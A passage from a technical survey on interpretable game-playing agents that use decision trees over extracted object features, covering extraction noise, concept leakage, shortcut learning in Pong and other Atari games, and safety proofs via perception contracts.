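Noisy features during training can also make a policy rely on the wrong object. The ball in Pong flickers, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this is why agents tended to follow the opponent's paddle, whose vertical position has a correlation of over 99% with the ball's. If a more reliable feature predicts a noisy one well, CART may likewise split on the reliable feature, even if that feature has nothing to do with the rules of the game.

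Another approach changes how the tree chooses its splits. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives an example of a split that is 80% accurate but always wrong if every input shifts by a small amount in the worst direction. Its method chooses splits for their accuracy in that worst case. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that robust training on images of handwritten digits moved most thresholds from near 0 or 1 to between 0.3 and 0.7, away from the usual pixel values. The robust models often lost some accuracy on clean data. Extraction errors are usually not the worst possible ones, so robust training might make a game-playing tree less accurate in exchange for protection it doesn't need.

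### Uncertainty and soft splits

The extractor could also report how uncertain each value is. Suppose it measures the ball 7 pixels above the paddle, with an error of 4.2 pixels in that difference, and all true differences were equally likely before the measurement. For an approaching ball, the hand-written tree's correct action is then UP with 76% probability, STAY with 23.5% and DOWN with 0.5%. The agent could choose the most probable action, or repeat its previous one when the probabilities are close. Schweimer and Scher's method calculates such probabilities, but they developed it for classifiers and did not test it in games. It also requires a realistic model of the errors, and a normal distribution does not describe missed objects.

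Soft splits build a similar idea into the tree. As *Distributed Decision Trees* (2014) defines it, the output of an inner node is

y = g(x) · y_left + (1 − g(x)) · y_right

where g(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input crosses the threshold. A small error then changes the weights of the two branches slightly instead of replacing one with the other.

*Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM* (2025) compared hard and soft trees with the same structure on image classification. The soft trees were more accurate when the thresholds varied, as they do in imperfect hardware, and more stable when the researchers replaced one pixel with noise. An error in a threshold affects a test the same way as an error in the feature, so these results are relevant to extraction errors, though they don't come from a game.

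Soft splits help less when a decision depends on a single test. An agent choosing between UP and STAY still switches where both have equal weight, which is the same threshold a hard split would use. The benefit comes from combining several uncertain tests. But to follow such a decision, a reader has to add up the weighted outputs of all the leaves, 32 at depth 5, instead of following one path of five tests. iTRACE avoids this by keeping its tests hard during play, so its tree lacks the robustness of soft splits.

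## When a feature carries more than its name says

A feature can pass every accuracy check and still mislead the reader of a tree. Suppose a Pong extractor reports "ball is near" as a probability, and anything above 0.5 counts as near. In 100 frames with a near ball, it reports 0.64 in the 50 where the opponent's paddle is in the upper half of the screen, and 0.61 in the 50 where it is in the lower half. The best shot goes where the opponent isn't, which takes a small move up in the first case and a small move down in the second. The feature list leaves out the opponent, but CART finds this test anyway:

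```
ball_is_near > 0.62 ?
  yes -> UP
  no  -> DOWN
```

The test separates the 100 frames by the opponent's position, although the printed rule appears to be about the ball, which is near in every frame. This is leakage, meaning that a named feature carries information its name does not cover. It differs from an extraction error because the feature is right about the ball in every frame and the leak makes the tree play better. Replacing each probability with the true value, 1, would make the tree always move up and be wrong half the time.

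Trees are good at exploiting leaks because CART uses only the order of a feature's values. It can split on a gap of 0.03 as well as on a gap of 0.9, provided that noise doesn't blur the gap. The usual concept loss barely penalizes such gaps. For a near ball, the loss is −ln of the reported probability. If an extractor reported 0.99 for some near balls and 0.97 for others, the losses would be only 0.01 and 0.03, and CART could separate the two groups by splitting at 0.98.

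### Conditions that favour leakage

Leakage is more likely when concepts are soft (probabilities or other real numbers instead of yes or no), when the extractor and the policy train together, and when the concept list lacks information necessary for the decision. Two groups showed this in 2021, both with classifiers rather than agents.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) predicted the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. They trained bottlenecks that each contained only one of the ten medical concepts in their data. The table shows the prediction error for three of these concepts and for the full set (lower is better). The last row uses the true concept values instead of predicted ones.

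| Training | Concept 1 | Concept 7 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single learned concept predicted the severity almost as well as all ten did, and far better than that concept's true value did, so it must have held a lot of information about the severity beyond what its name describes. Margeloiu and colleagues considered the sequential models comparable to the true values, but those models had slightly lower error than the true values for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, which suggests that their concepts also held a little extra information.

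*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows that concept predictions in a sequential model can leak information beyond the concepts they are named for. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The true answer was always no, so the concepts were useless for telling odd digits from even ones, and the network was not trained for that task. Yet a second network that received only the two predicted probabilities got this right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do so because each probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept, and therefore also reflects what the digit looks like.

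One experiment on incomplete concepts used three independent random numbers, and the task was to decide whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had concepts for the signs of the first two only. A network given those two true signs had an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two outputs also encoded the third sign, which each predicted with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled third output didn't fix this, since it captured the missing sign in some runs but not in others.

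Yes-or-no concepts are safer than probabilities, but they can still carry extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images and used the side each image fell on as a meaningless concept. A model given one such concept could tell odd digits from even ones with 56% accuracy when the concept was a binary value and 59% when it was a probability. With 100 concepts, accuracy rose to 78% and 92%, respectively. Each binary value records only which side of a boundary the image is on, but enough of them together describe much of the picture. A tree with hundreds of binary inputs could therefore base its decisions on combinations that no name describes.

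### Measuring a leak

Concept accuracy doesn't detect leakage, as the Pong example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead compare how much a predicted concept ĉ and its true value c reveal about the label y, which for a policy would be the action. Their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

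Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to specify the label. In the 100 Pong frames, specifying the correct action takes one bit. The true concept is always "near", so it gives no information about the action. All of that bit can be obtained from the probability, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), similarly measures how much more information two predicted concepts give about each other than their true values do.

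Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy but different amounts of leakage. On pictures of simple 3D shapes, two jointly trained models predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, one model still made no mistakes, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Their training differed only in the weight of the concept loss, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Raising the weight generally reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and at weights above about 10 the models often learned the task badly.

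Such a drop after correction reliably indicates leakage, but a model can leak without showing one. Parisini and colleagues found that some models that represent each concept as a vector respond better to corrections even though they leak more.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four kinds of bottleneck. The CTL was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for ECBM. Each figure comes from one training run. ECBM scored well because it predicts the label from the image instead of its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information about the label, but they don't explain the prediction either. A tree can't bypass its inputs like this, so a low score is more meaningful for trees. Mutual information is also hard to estimate reliably. *Measuring Leakage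 in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a related measure and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

### Using a tree to find the leak

An average score doesn't show which decisions a leak affects. A tree could, but Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) explain in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* why comparing a tree grown on true concepts with one grown on predicted concepts fails. Even if both trees test the same concept at the root, the one grown on predicted concepts may use a threshold such as 0.8, which sends different examples to each side. Every later split then works on a different group, so a split that appears in only one tree may come from a leak or just from the different grouping.

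Their method makes the second tree an extension of the first:

1. Train a concept predictor, and separately grow a tree on the true binary concepts. No leak can affect this tree.
2. Take the examples in one leaf. For the concepts tested on the way there, replace the true values with predicted probabilities. Keep the true values of all other concepts.
3. Try to grow a subtree from that leaf, with the same minimum number of examples per leaf as before.
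4. Repeat this for every leaf, and attach any subtrees to the original tree.

All the examples in a leaf share the same true values for the concepts on its path. If a probability for one of those concepts can still separate them by label, it must carry information beyond the concept's true value. The information gain of the split (the reduction in entropy) therefore estimates the leak at that point in the tree. The minimum leaf size stays the same so that the subtree can't appear merely because smaller groups are allowed.

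Ragkousis and Parbhoo tried this on the digits 6, 8 and 9, with length, thickness and width as concepts. The first tree had 15 paths. With a separately trained concept predictor, three paths gained a subtree, and the largest leak, 0.23 bits, raised the accuracy on its path from 45% to 58%. With a jointly trained predictor, six paths gained a subtree. The leak on that same path was 0.97 bits, and its accuracy reached 81%. In both cases, the other paths could still be read at face value.

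Some leaks had a plausible meaning. Two woodpecker species shared a leaf because the available concepts couldn't tell them apart. The subtree separated them by whether the predicted probability of a solid breast pattern was at least 70%. The red-headed species has a plain white breast, while the red-bellied one often has orange spots, so the probability likely stood in for a missing concept, "spotted breast". Other leaks made no sense. In intensive-care records, one subtree rated patients as more likely to survive if the predicted probability that their kidneys were in severe condition was over 90%. That rule appeared when the minimum leaf size was 30 patients. With a minimum of 50 or 70, the tree needed no leaky splits.

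The method should work for game agents, since a program can read the true values from the console's memory, but it needs a change for coordinates. A leaf reached by "ball_y > 100" contains many different ball heights, so a further split on the reported height may be legitimate. Only the gain beyond that of the best split on the true height in the same leaf would count as leakage.

### Concepts labelled by foundation models

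iTRACE relies on vision-language models to define and label features, which raises the question of whether such features leak more. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, examined this for image classifiers. Their measure, LEAK, starts with the concepts whose true values have the least to do with the label. One linear classifier predicts the label from the true values of these concepts and another from the predicted values. If the second does better, the predicted concepts contain something extra. Debole and colleagues add the remaining concepts one at a time, average the gaps (counting negative ones as zero), and rescale the result so that the maximum is 1.

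In one example, a model that decides whether a celebrity in a photograph is male raises its score by using the concept "young" to store the name of a basketball team written in the picture. Someone reading the explanation would conclude that the person's age mattered, when the model had responded to the text.

The table compares an ordinary bottleneck, trained on the labels that came with the data, with VLG-CBM, which gets its labels from a model that locates described objects in pictures. The label score is F1 and the concept score is based on AUC, with 1 as the best value for both. (Several concept scores are below 0.5, which would be worse than guessing on the usual scale, so Debole and colleagues may have rescaled them.)

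| Pictures | Concept labels | Label score | Concept score | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | supplied | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Simple shapes | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces | supplied | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | supplied | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Debole and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. The leakage results in the table support this, since the shape concepts leaked despite being nearly perfectly accurate, and the bird concepts with the higher accuracy leaked more. However, accurate concepts did tend to be better separated from one another, so accuracy is related to quality in some way. The face results are the most worrying, because VLG-CBM scored 0.98 out of 1 on classification with concepts that mostly didn't match their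 names. The labelling models in this study are small and old by current standards, and better labels would probably improve the concept scores, but even the supplied labels didn't prevent leakage.

LEAK may also understate the risk for trees. A linear classifier can't use information in a middle band of a feature, such as probabilities between 0.61 and 0.64, but a tree can isolate that band with two tests.

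### Features that reward has shaped

Agents whose extractor keeps learning from reward come closest to joint training. INSIGHT refines object coordinates while the agent learns to play, so a ball coordinate could drift towards any value that helps the score. A coordinate loss with a weight of 2 counteracts this drift. However, Luo and colleagues apply the loss only in the last of several passes over each batch of experience, because applying it in every pass made the agent play worse. In the other passes, reward alone changes the inner layers from which the extractor computes the coordinates.

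In every game except Breakout, refinement reduced the extractor's error for the objects that the policy used; in Breakout that error doubled. The error over all objects rose in seven of the nine games, though often only slightly. The Breakout result is what one would expect if the coordinates had begun to carry other information, but it doesn't prove that they had, because the size of an error doesn't show what the error depends on. For example, one extractor might place the ball three pixels too high or too low at random, while another places it three pixels too high when the opponent is in the upper half of the screen and three too low otherwise. Both have an average error of three pixels, but only the second extractor's error carries information about the opponent's position.

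Luo and colleagues didn't test whether INSIGHT's coordinates also carry information about other objects, so we don't know if they do. The test would be simple in Atari games, where the console's memory contains the true positions of most objects. One could subtract the ball's true height from the reported height and check whether the positions of other objects predict the difference.

Grupen used a different leakage test on teams of agents whose bottleneck resembled a jointly trained one, replacing each agent's concept estimates with the true values. A resulting drop in reward can indicate a leak, but it can also mean that the policy has learned to compensate for the usual errors in the estimates.

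### Defences and their cost

Freezing the extractor before the policy learns stops reward from shaping the features. In INSIGHT, this lowered the return in all five games of the main comparison. LICORICE also freezes its concept predictor, yet reached nearly the full return, probably because it had collected labels from states that a good policy visits and its concept lists were complete. Freezing therefore lowers the return little when the features already suffice. It doesn't remove existing leaks, as the digits experiment showed.

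Making concepts binary removes the small differences in probability that a tree could split on. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to restrict the information that gets through. Binary concepts work best if the tree also learns from true values, since a tree fitted to binary predictions can still exploit a pattern in their mistakes. The loss of accuracy varies. In Ragkousis and Parbhoo's experiments, switching from probabilities to binary concepts lowered a tree's accuracy from 55.6% to 46.5% on birds with an incomplete concept list, but only from 83.1% to 81.7% on the intensive-care records. *Prism* (2026) put a bottleneck of discrete concepts into a Go-playing agent without any measurable loss of performance. Those concepts have numbers instead of names, though, so the result doesn't show that a readable list would perform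 as well.

For coordinates, the equivalent is rounding to whole pixels. The fractional part of a reported height, such as 100.2 or 100.4, could encode the opponent's position without anyone noticing. Rounding removes this with almost no downside, but it can't remove a drift of three pixels.

When binary concepts do much worse than soft ones, Mahinpei and colleagues recommend treating the gap as a sign that the concept list needs revision. In the Pong example, the designer would add the opponent's height to the list. The tree would keep its return, and the rule would now include the opponent explicitly.

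However, designers can't always find the missing concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is then necessary, and calls it benign if the extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction overwrites. To encourage this separation, the paper adds a loss that measures the model's errors when all the concepts are set to their true values. On bird pictures with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. The first model's accuracy also rose when people corrected its concepts, and its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were largely the same as the other model's.

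This is a strong argument against sacrificing accuracy just to eliminate leakage, but it carries less weight for a tree that people want to read. For such a tree, the main benefit would be moving the extra information into separate inputs. A reader would then see an obviously unreadable test on "r7" instead of a leaky test on "ball is near" that only looks readable. Espinosa Zarlenga also leaves aside the danger that leaks make shortcuts easier to learn, arguing that shortcuts affect all neural networks. This danger matters for an agent because a hidden dependence on the opponent can fail as soon as the opponent plays differently.

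Another option is to correct feature values during play, if decisions are slow enough to allow it. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that using true concept values partly made up for the difference between a simulator and the real world. If a feature is leaky, the same correction can do harm, as in the opening example.

Editing frames can expose leaks as well as wrongly named features, and it doesn't reduce the agent's return because it leaves the agent unchanged. If moving only the opponent changes "ball is near" from 0.64 to 0.61, the feature leaks information about the opponent, and if the change crosses a threshold in the tree, it affects the decision. The edited scenes should resemble real play, because an extractor may react to an impossible picture in ways that never occur in a game. The test finds only leaks from things someone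 thought to change, so a feature that depends on the score display will pass if every edited frame shows the same score.

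## What a readable tree reveals, and what still rests on the extractor

A leaky feature can make a faulty rule look sensible, but when features match their names, a tree can expose such a rule even in an agent that plays well. The best example is from Pong, where a decision tree led researchers to a shortcut that earlier work on the game had missed.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues followed a decision through a SCoBots tree for Pong and found that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game keeps moving the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height, with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6%, so an agent that stays level with the opponent is nearly always level with the ball.

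The convolutional agents also relied on the opponent. The saliency map, the usual way of inspecting such agents, highlighted both paddles and the ball. That looks sensible, since a good player might watch the opponent in order to aim away from it. The map shows that the opponent matters but not how the network uses it, whereas a test in a tree shows the quantity, the threshold and the action that follows.

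Delfosse and colleagues confirmed the finding by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play, although the ball was still visible. The researchers then retrained the SCoBots with the opponent removed from their object list, and the new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Agents that received an extra reward for keeping the paddle near the ball didn't learn to rely on the opponent either.

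Their other example is Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to free her joey from a group of monkeys. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learn to do that instead. Unguided SCoBots did not complete the level but scored 2,777, close to the human reference score of 3,035. Delfosse and colleagues then added a reward for climbing and for moving the right way along each platform, and the guided agents reached the joey every time. This example is weaker evidence that a readable tree is useful, because anyone who watches the agent can see that it stays at the bottom. The named features mainly helped with writing the new reward.

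### Altered games as a test

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) turned such altered games into a test suite called HackAtari, with more than 220 variations of 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory during play. In the Pong variation LazyEnemy, a program checks the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, which freezes the opponent in place.

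Most variations make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still. A lower score on such a variation suggests that the agent had learned a shortcut. To check the difficulty, Blüml and colleagues recruited well over 100 people, each of whom practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People did better on the variation in 13 games and worse in two, one of which was Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The neural agents lost much of their performance in most games. Even IMPALA, which coped best, lost more than half in 10 of the 15.

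SCoBots with decision trees had the smallest overall performance drop of the agents tested, 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But they still did badly on many variations that changed how the game works rather than how it looks. Readable features therefore don't prevent shortcuts, but they let someone who reads the tree and knows the game find them.

The trees' resistance to colour changes is also weak evidence that a visual extractor would be as robust. SCoBots get their objects from the console's memory, where repainting a car doesn't change its position. An extractor trained on the original colours might not find the car at all, so a tree that plays from the screen could lose considerably more than 20%.

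### Editing the rules by hand

A person can also correct a readable policy without retraining it. One of the six conditions in INTERPRETER's Pong program tested the opponent's height, `Enemy.y`. Kohler and colleagues replaced it with `Ball.y`, and the edited program played as well as before in the normal game and kept its performance in LazyEnemy.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that is meant to rescue divers, but the points come from destroying enemies, so agents rarely bring divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues put one line at the top of a program with 32 nodes:

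```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

After the edit, the program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. Making the same change in a neural network would probably have required designing a new reward and training again.

The new line also makes the program depend heavily on a single feature, because it overrides every line below it. It presumably works because the slot contains zeros when there is no diver. If an extractor mistook a shark for a diver, the submarine would rise no matter what else was on the screen. Kohler and colleagues didn't have this problem because they, like Delfosse and colleagues, read nearly exact object positions from the console's memory.

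### The same shortcut inside an extractor

Delfosse and colleagues assumed a working extractor so that they could focus on how the agent chooses its actions. That is reasonable, but the correlation that misled their agents could also mislead an extractor.

A network trained to report the ball's height from ordinary Pong frames could learn to ignore the ball, which is tiny and flickers, and estimate the height from the opponent's paddle, which is large and always visible. Since the ball's and paddle's heights have a correlation of 0.996, the network's typical error would be √(1 − 0.996²), or 0.089 standard deviations. If the ball is equally likely to be at any of 156 heights, one standard deviation is 45 pixels, so the error is about 4 pixels. Roughly four in five of these estimates would count as correct under the five-pixel tolerance used to evaluate OCAtari.

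A tree that received this feature would test "ball_y − paddle_y > 4", like the hand-written tree. It would play reasonably well and appear to use no shortcut, but it would fail as soon as the opponent disappeared. Removing the opponent from the feature list wouldn't help, because the extractor would still use the opponent to estimate the ball's height. A detector that has to draw a box around the ball is less likely to develop this fault than a network that only outputs coordinates. With either kind, hiding the opponent in some frames and comparing the extractor's output with the ball's true height would quickly expose the problem.

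### What the Pong proof covers

Besides reading a tree to find faults, people can use a proof to rule a fault out. VIPER's tree for toy Pong has only 31 nodes, which made a complete proof possible. The field is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step. Bastani and colleagues had to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 2 · 20/1 = 40 steps. Each return counts as a new start, so this implies the agent never loses.

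The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and each leaf of the tree moves the paddle in a fixed way. The possible states therefore fall into regions within which the next state is a linear function of the current one. Bastani and colleagues wrote the game's rules, the tree and the claim "the ball does not return" as one formula of linear inequalities, then used the program Z3 to search for values that satisfy it. If no such values exist, the tree never loses. Otherwise, the values describe a game that it loses.

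Bastani and colleagues found the losing start near the edge this way and fixed it by adding a node to the tree. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem, although this changes the game rather than the policy. The neural network they had distilled did not lose from that starting position, but they could not check whether it lost from others.

They couldn't prove the same for Atari Pong because they had no model of how that game moves from one state to the next. Instead, they measured robustness, which is the largest ε such that changing every input by up to ε leaves the action the same. For the 769-node tree, ε was between 0.5 and 2.8 at five random states, and each calculation took under three seconds. Reluplex, a neural network verifier, took between 12 and 649 seconds per state for a comparable network at four of these states. At the fifth, it gave no answer after an hour.

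If the tree's inputs are in pixels, the three-pixel noise in the SCoBots experiments exceeds the guaranteed margin ε at all five states. The action would often stay the same anyway, because ε is the margin for the worst combination of errors.

Both results apply to the tree's inputs, not to the screen. In a footnote about Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues defend working from these inputs: "We believe that this limitation is reasonable for safety-critical systems". They add that most verification requires a model of the system in terms of such a state anyway. It makes sense to state the safety property in terms of positions, since "the ball never gets past the paddle" would be very hard to express in pixels. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) similarly notes that safety properties are harder to define for images. But the tree's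 inputs may still differ from the true positions. An agent that plays from the screen gets its positions only from the extractor, whereas a robot may have sensors that measure its joint angles.

### A guarantee for the extractor and the tree together

Researchers can allow for imperfect inputs in a safety proof by first bounding the extractor's error on a set of frames, then proving that the tree is safe for every input within that bound.

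Suppose the extractor always recognises an approaching ball and reports the heights of the ball and the paddle to within e pixels each. The reported difference is then off by at most 2e pixels. The hand-written Pong tree moves the paddle up when the reported difference is more than 4, so it always does so when the ball is actually more than 4 + 2e pixels above the paddle. It may wrongly move the paddle down when the ball is less than 2e − 4 pixels above it.

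| Error bound e | Certain to follow the ball beyond | May move away from the ball within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 pixels | never |
| 1 | 6 pixels | never |
| 2 | 8 pixels | never |
| 3 | 10 pixels | 2 pixels |

The paddle extends 8 pixels above and below its centre. With an error of up to 2 pixels, the tree therefore moves towards any ball that the paddle would otherwise miss, and never moves away from the ball. With an error of 3 pixels, it may stay still while a ball passes 9 pixels from the centre. A full proof would also have to show that the paddle is fast enough. The two-pixel requirement follows from the tree's thresholds, which is an advantage of a readable policy.

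Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general form of this argument, called a perception contract. The contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of readings that the extractor might produce. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e, the reading h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every reading y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.

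R is a set of safe states, h is the extractor, g is the controller (here the tree), and f gives the next state. The environment e covers factors such as fog. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in R never leaves it.

Correctness concerns only the tree and the rules of the game, so a solver can often prove it, but conformance depends on how a neural network processes images. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that if a simpler description replaces the network, someone still has to prove that the description covers everything the network does. They offer statistical evidence for this instead of a formal proof.

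Hsieh and colleagues started from the safety requirement, as in the Pong example. They calculated the largest set of readings that would keep the system safe, then measured how often the real network's readings fell inside it. They tested this in simulation on a lane-keeping vehicle and on a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. Under some conditions, more than 90% of the readings fell inside the set, but in parts of the state space the match was much poorer.

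Miao and colleagues tested whether a simulated car could stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They ran 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe when the controllers received the exact state. When two neural networks instead located the lane and the other car in camera images, 45 were unsafe. Those 45 were every scenario with fog or rain, and the researchers had chosen that weather to be extreme.

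Miao and colleagues corrected the readings during the drive by using the contract in reverse. They trained another network on 5,000 pairs of true states and readings to predict, from each reading, a set of states that could have caused it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous state in that set were the true one. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased driving time by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set, so the guarantee did not apply.

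On test data the network had not trained on, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If failures were independent, ten consecutive readings would have a 60% chance of including at least one failure. A single failure need not cause an accident, but 91.2% is far from the "every state and every environment" that the theorem assumes.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used a similar set of possible true values to land a real quadcopter safely, while a controller without the set failed. Their contract guarantees only with high probability that the set contains the true value. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats new surroundings as a separate problem. It builds a model of perception from samples, proves safety for that model, and then checks whether the guarantee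 still holds where the system is deployed.

### Proofs that start from the image

Controllers that turn images directly into actions are hard to verify because no formula describes which image a camera will produce in a given state. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the camera with a network trained to generate the image from the state. The training gives extra weight to the pixels that influence the controller most. A verifier then calculates bounds on all the states the system could reach from a range of starting states.

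The tests covered a simulated braking car and three small control tasks, using greyscale images of sizes such as 96 by 96 pixels. For CartPole, which has four state variables, the verifier left 8.18% of the starting states undecided within its time limit, compared with 21.88% when it halved every dimension. Most of the remaining imprecision came from the image part of the system. The proof covers only images drawn by the substitute network, so someone still has to show that these match the camera's images closely enough.

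Pong can be tested more directly, because a program can place the objects by overwriting the console's memory, as HackAtari does, and let the console draw the frame. The ball has 160 horizontal and 156 vertical positions, and each paddle has 156 heights, which gives about 607 million combinations. The small network in iTRACE processed 32 frames in 0.004 seconds, and an extractor that fast could process every combination in about 21 hours. If the extractor uses one frame at a time and its input excludes the score, this would test conformance on every possible arrangement. Each additional free-moving object would multiply the number of frames by about 25,000, so the method would not work for Space Invaders.

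### What interpretability scores count

Common measures of a policy's interpretability usually leave out the extractor. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* measures interpretability by the number of leaves. Pruning a tree for the simulated moon landing reduced it from 1,024 leaves to 32, while its return fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The tree became far more interpretable by this measure, but the leaf count would be the same if the inputs were called F1 to F8. The paper acknowledges that the content of the nodes may matter more than their number, and leaves studies with people to future work.

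In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use two measures instead, which correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. They use the time a policy takes to compute one action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. But run time also depends on the software. In the INTERPRETER experiments, policies with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per decision as Python programs and 236 as scikit-learn trees. For the 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python code without loops or array operations before measuring it.

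The study compared about 40,000 policies distilled from neural networks. Trees ran faster than networks, but small networks sometimes did better on size. No type of policy was best everywhere. A network offered the best compromise between return and interpretability in the moon-landing task, while a tree did in Pong. Networks that scored better on these measures were also faster to verify, which suggests the measures capture something useful.

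All the Atari policies in that study received lists of objects, so neither measure includes an extractor. This is fair for comparing policies that share the same inputs. A tree of 64 tests takes up a few kilobytes and an extractor with a million weights about four megabytes, so including the extractor would hide any difference between a small tree and a large one. But comparing the tree alone with a network that plays from pixels would be unfair, because the network's size includes its own image processing.

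The number of inputs was the best predictor of both scores across tasks. An extractor that packs more information into fewer numbers can therefore improve a policy's score while making each number harder to understand.

Studies with people don't necessarily avoid the problem. In the ReShap study, participants could trace a path without knowing what the features represented. In the INTERPRETER study, 19 machine learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods, partly on whether one could check that the agent acts for the right reasons, and gave INTERPRETER the highest ratings. That is a good question to ask, but the ratings are opinions about policies whose object positions were almost exact. A stricter study would give participants a policy with a known fault, sometimes in the tree and sometimes in the extractor, and count how often they find it.

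### Has the opacity only moved?

Critics can argue that a readable tree on top of an unreadable extractor explains very little. Without the tree, a network turns the picture into an action. With it, a network still turns the picture into features, and the tree handles only the remaining step from features to action. In the extreme case, the extractor outputs a single feature called "up_is_best" and the tree needs one test. That would not be an acceptable explanation, but leakage can produce much the same result under a name like "ball is near". The learned features in ReShap were close to this, since training had already shaped them to make the teacher's action easy to compute. Hsieh and colleagues' remark about shifting the problem limits the objection to verification, and they still consider the shift worthwhile.

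The best reply is that the extractor, the part left unexplained, is easier to check than the tree's decisions. A program can read the console's memory to check whether the ball is at height 120, but it may become clear only many steps later, if at all, whether moving up was the right decision. Miao and colleagues rely on this division when they point out that, apart from the perception network, their car is an ordinary control system for which engineers already have good methods. Delfosse and colleagues also defend training the parts separately, arguing that this makes each problem simpler.

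Separating the extractor from the tree also helps to locate faults. All 54 driving scenarios were safe with the exact state, so the 45 failures must have come from perception. In Pong, the object positions were almost exact and the agents still collapsed without the opponent, so the fault was in the policy. Neither conclusion would have been possible with a single network from pixels to actions. But this method requires the true state, which is readily available in a simulator and hard to obtain elsewhere. It also works less well if the tree has learned to compensate for the extractor's errors.

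A more demanding view is that tests are not enough and researchers must also examine the extractor's internals. Mechanistic analysis tries to identify which computations inside a network produce its output. If it showed that an extractor finds the ball by detecting any small white patch, researchers could predict that a white digit would cause errors without having seen such a frame. The 12 driving scenarios that remained unsafe partly support this view. Miao and colleagues say that any method that learns its error bounds from data faces the same problem, since the data may not include the conditions that cause the largest errors.

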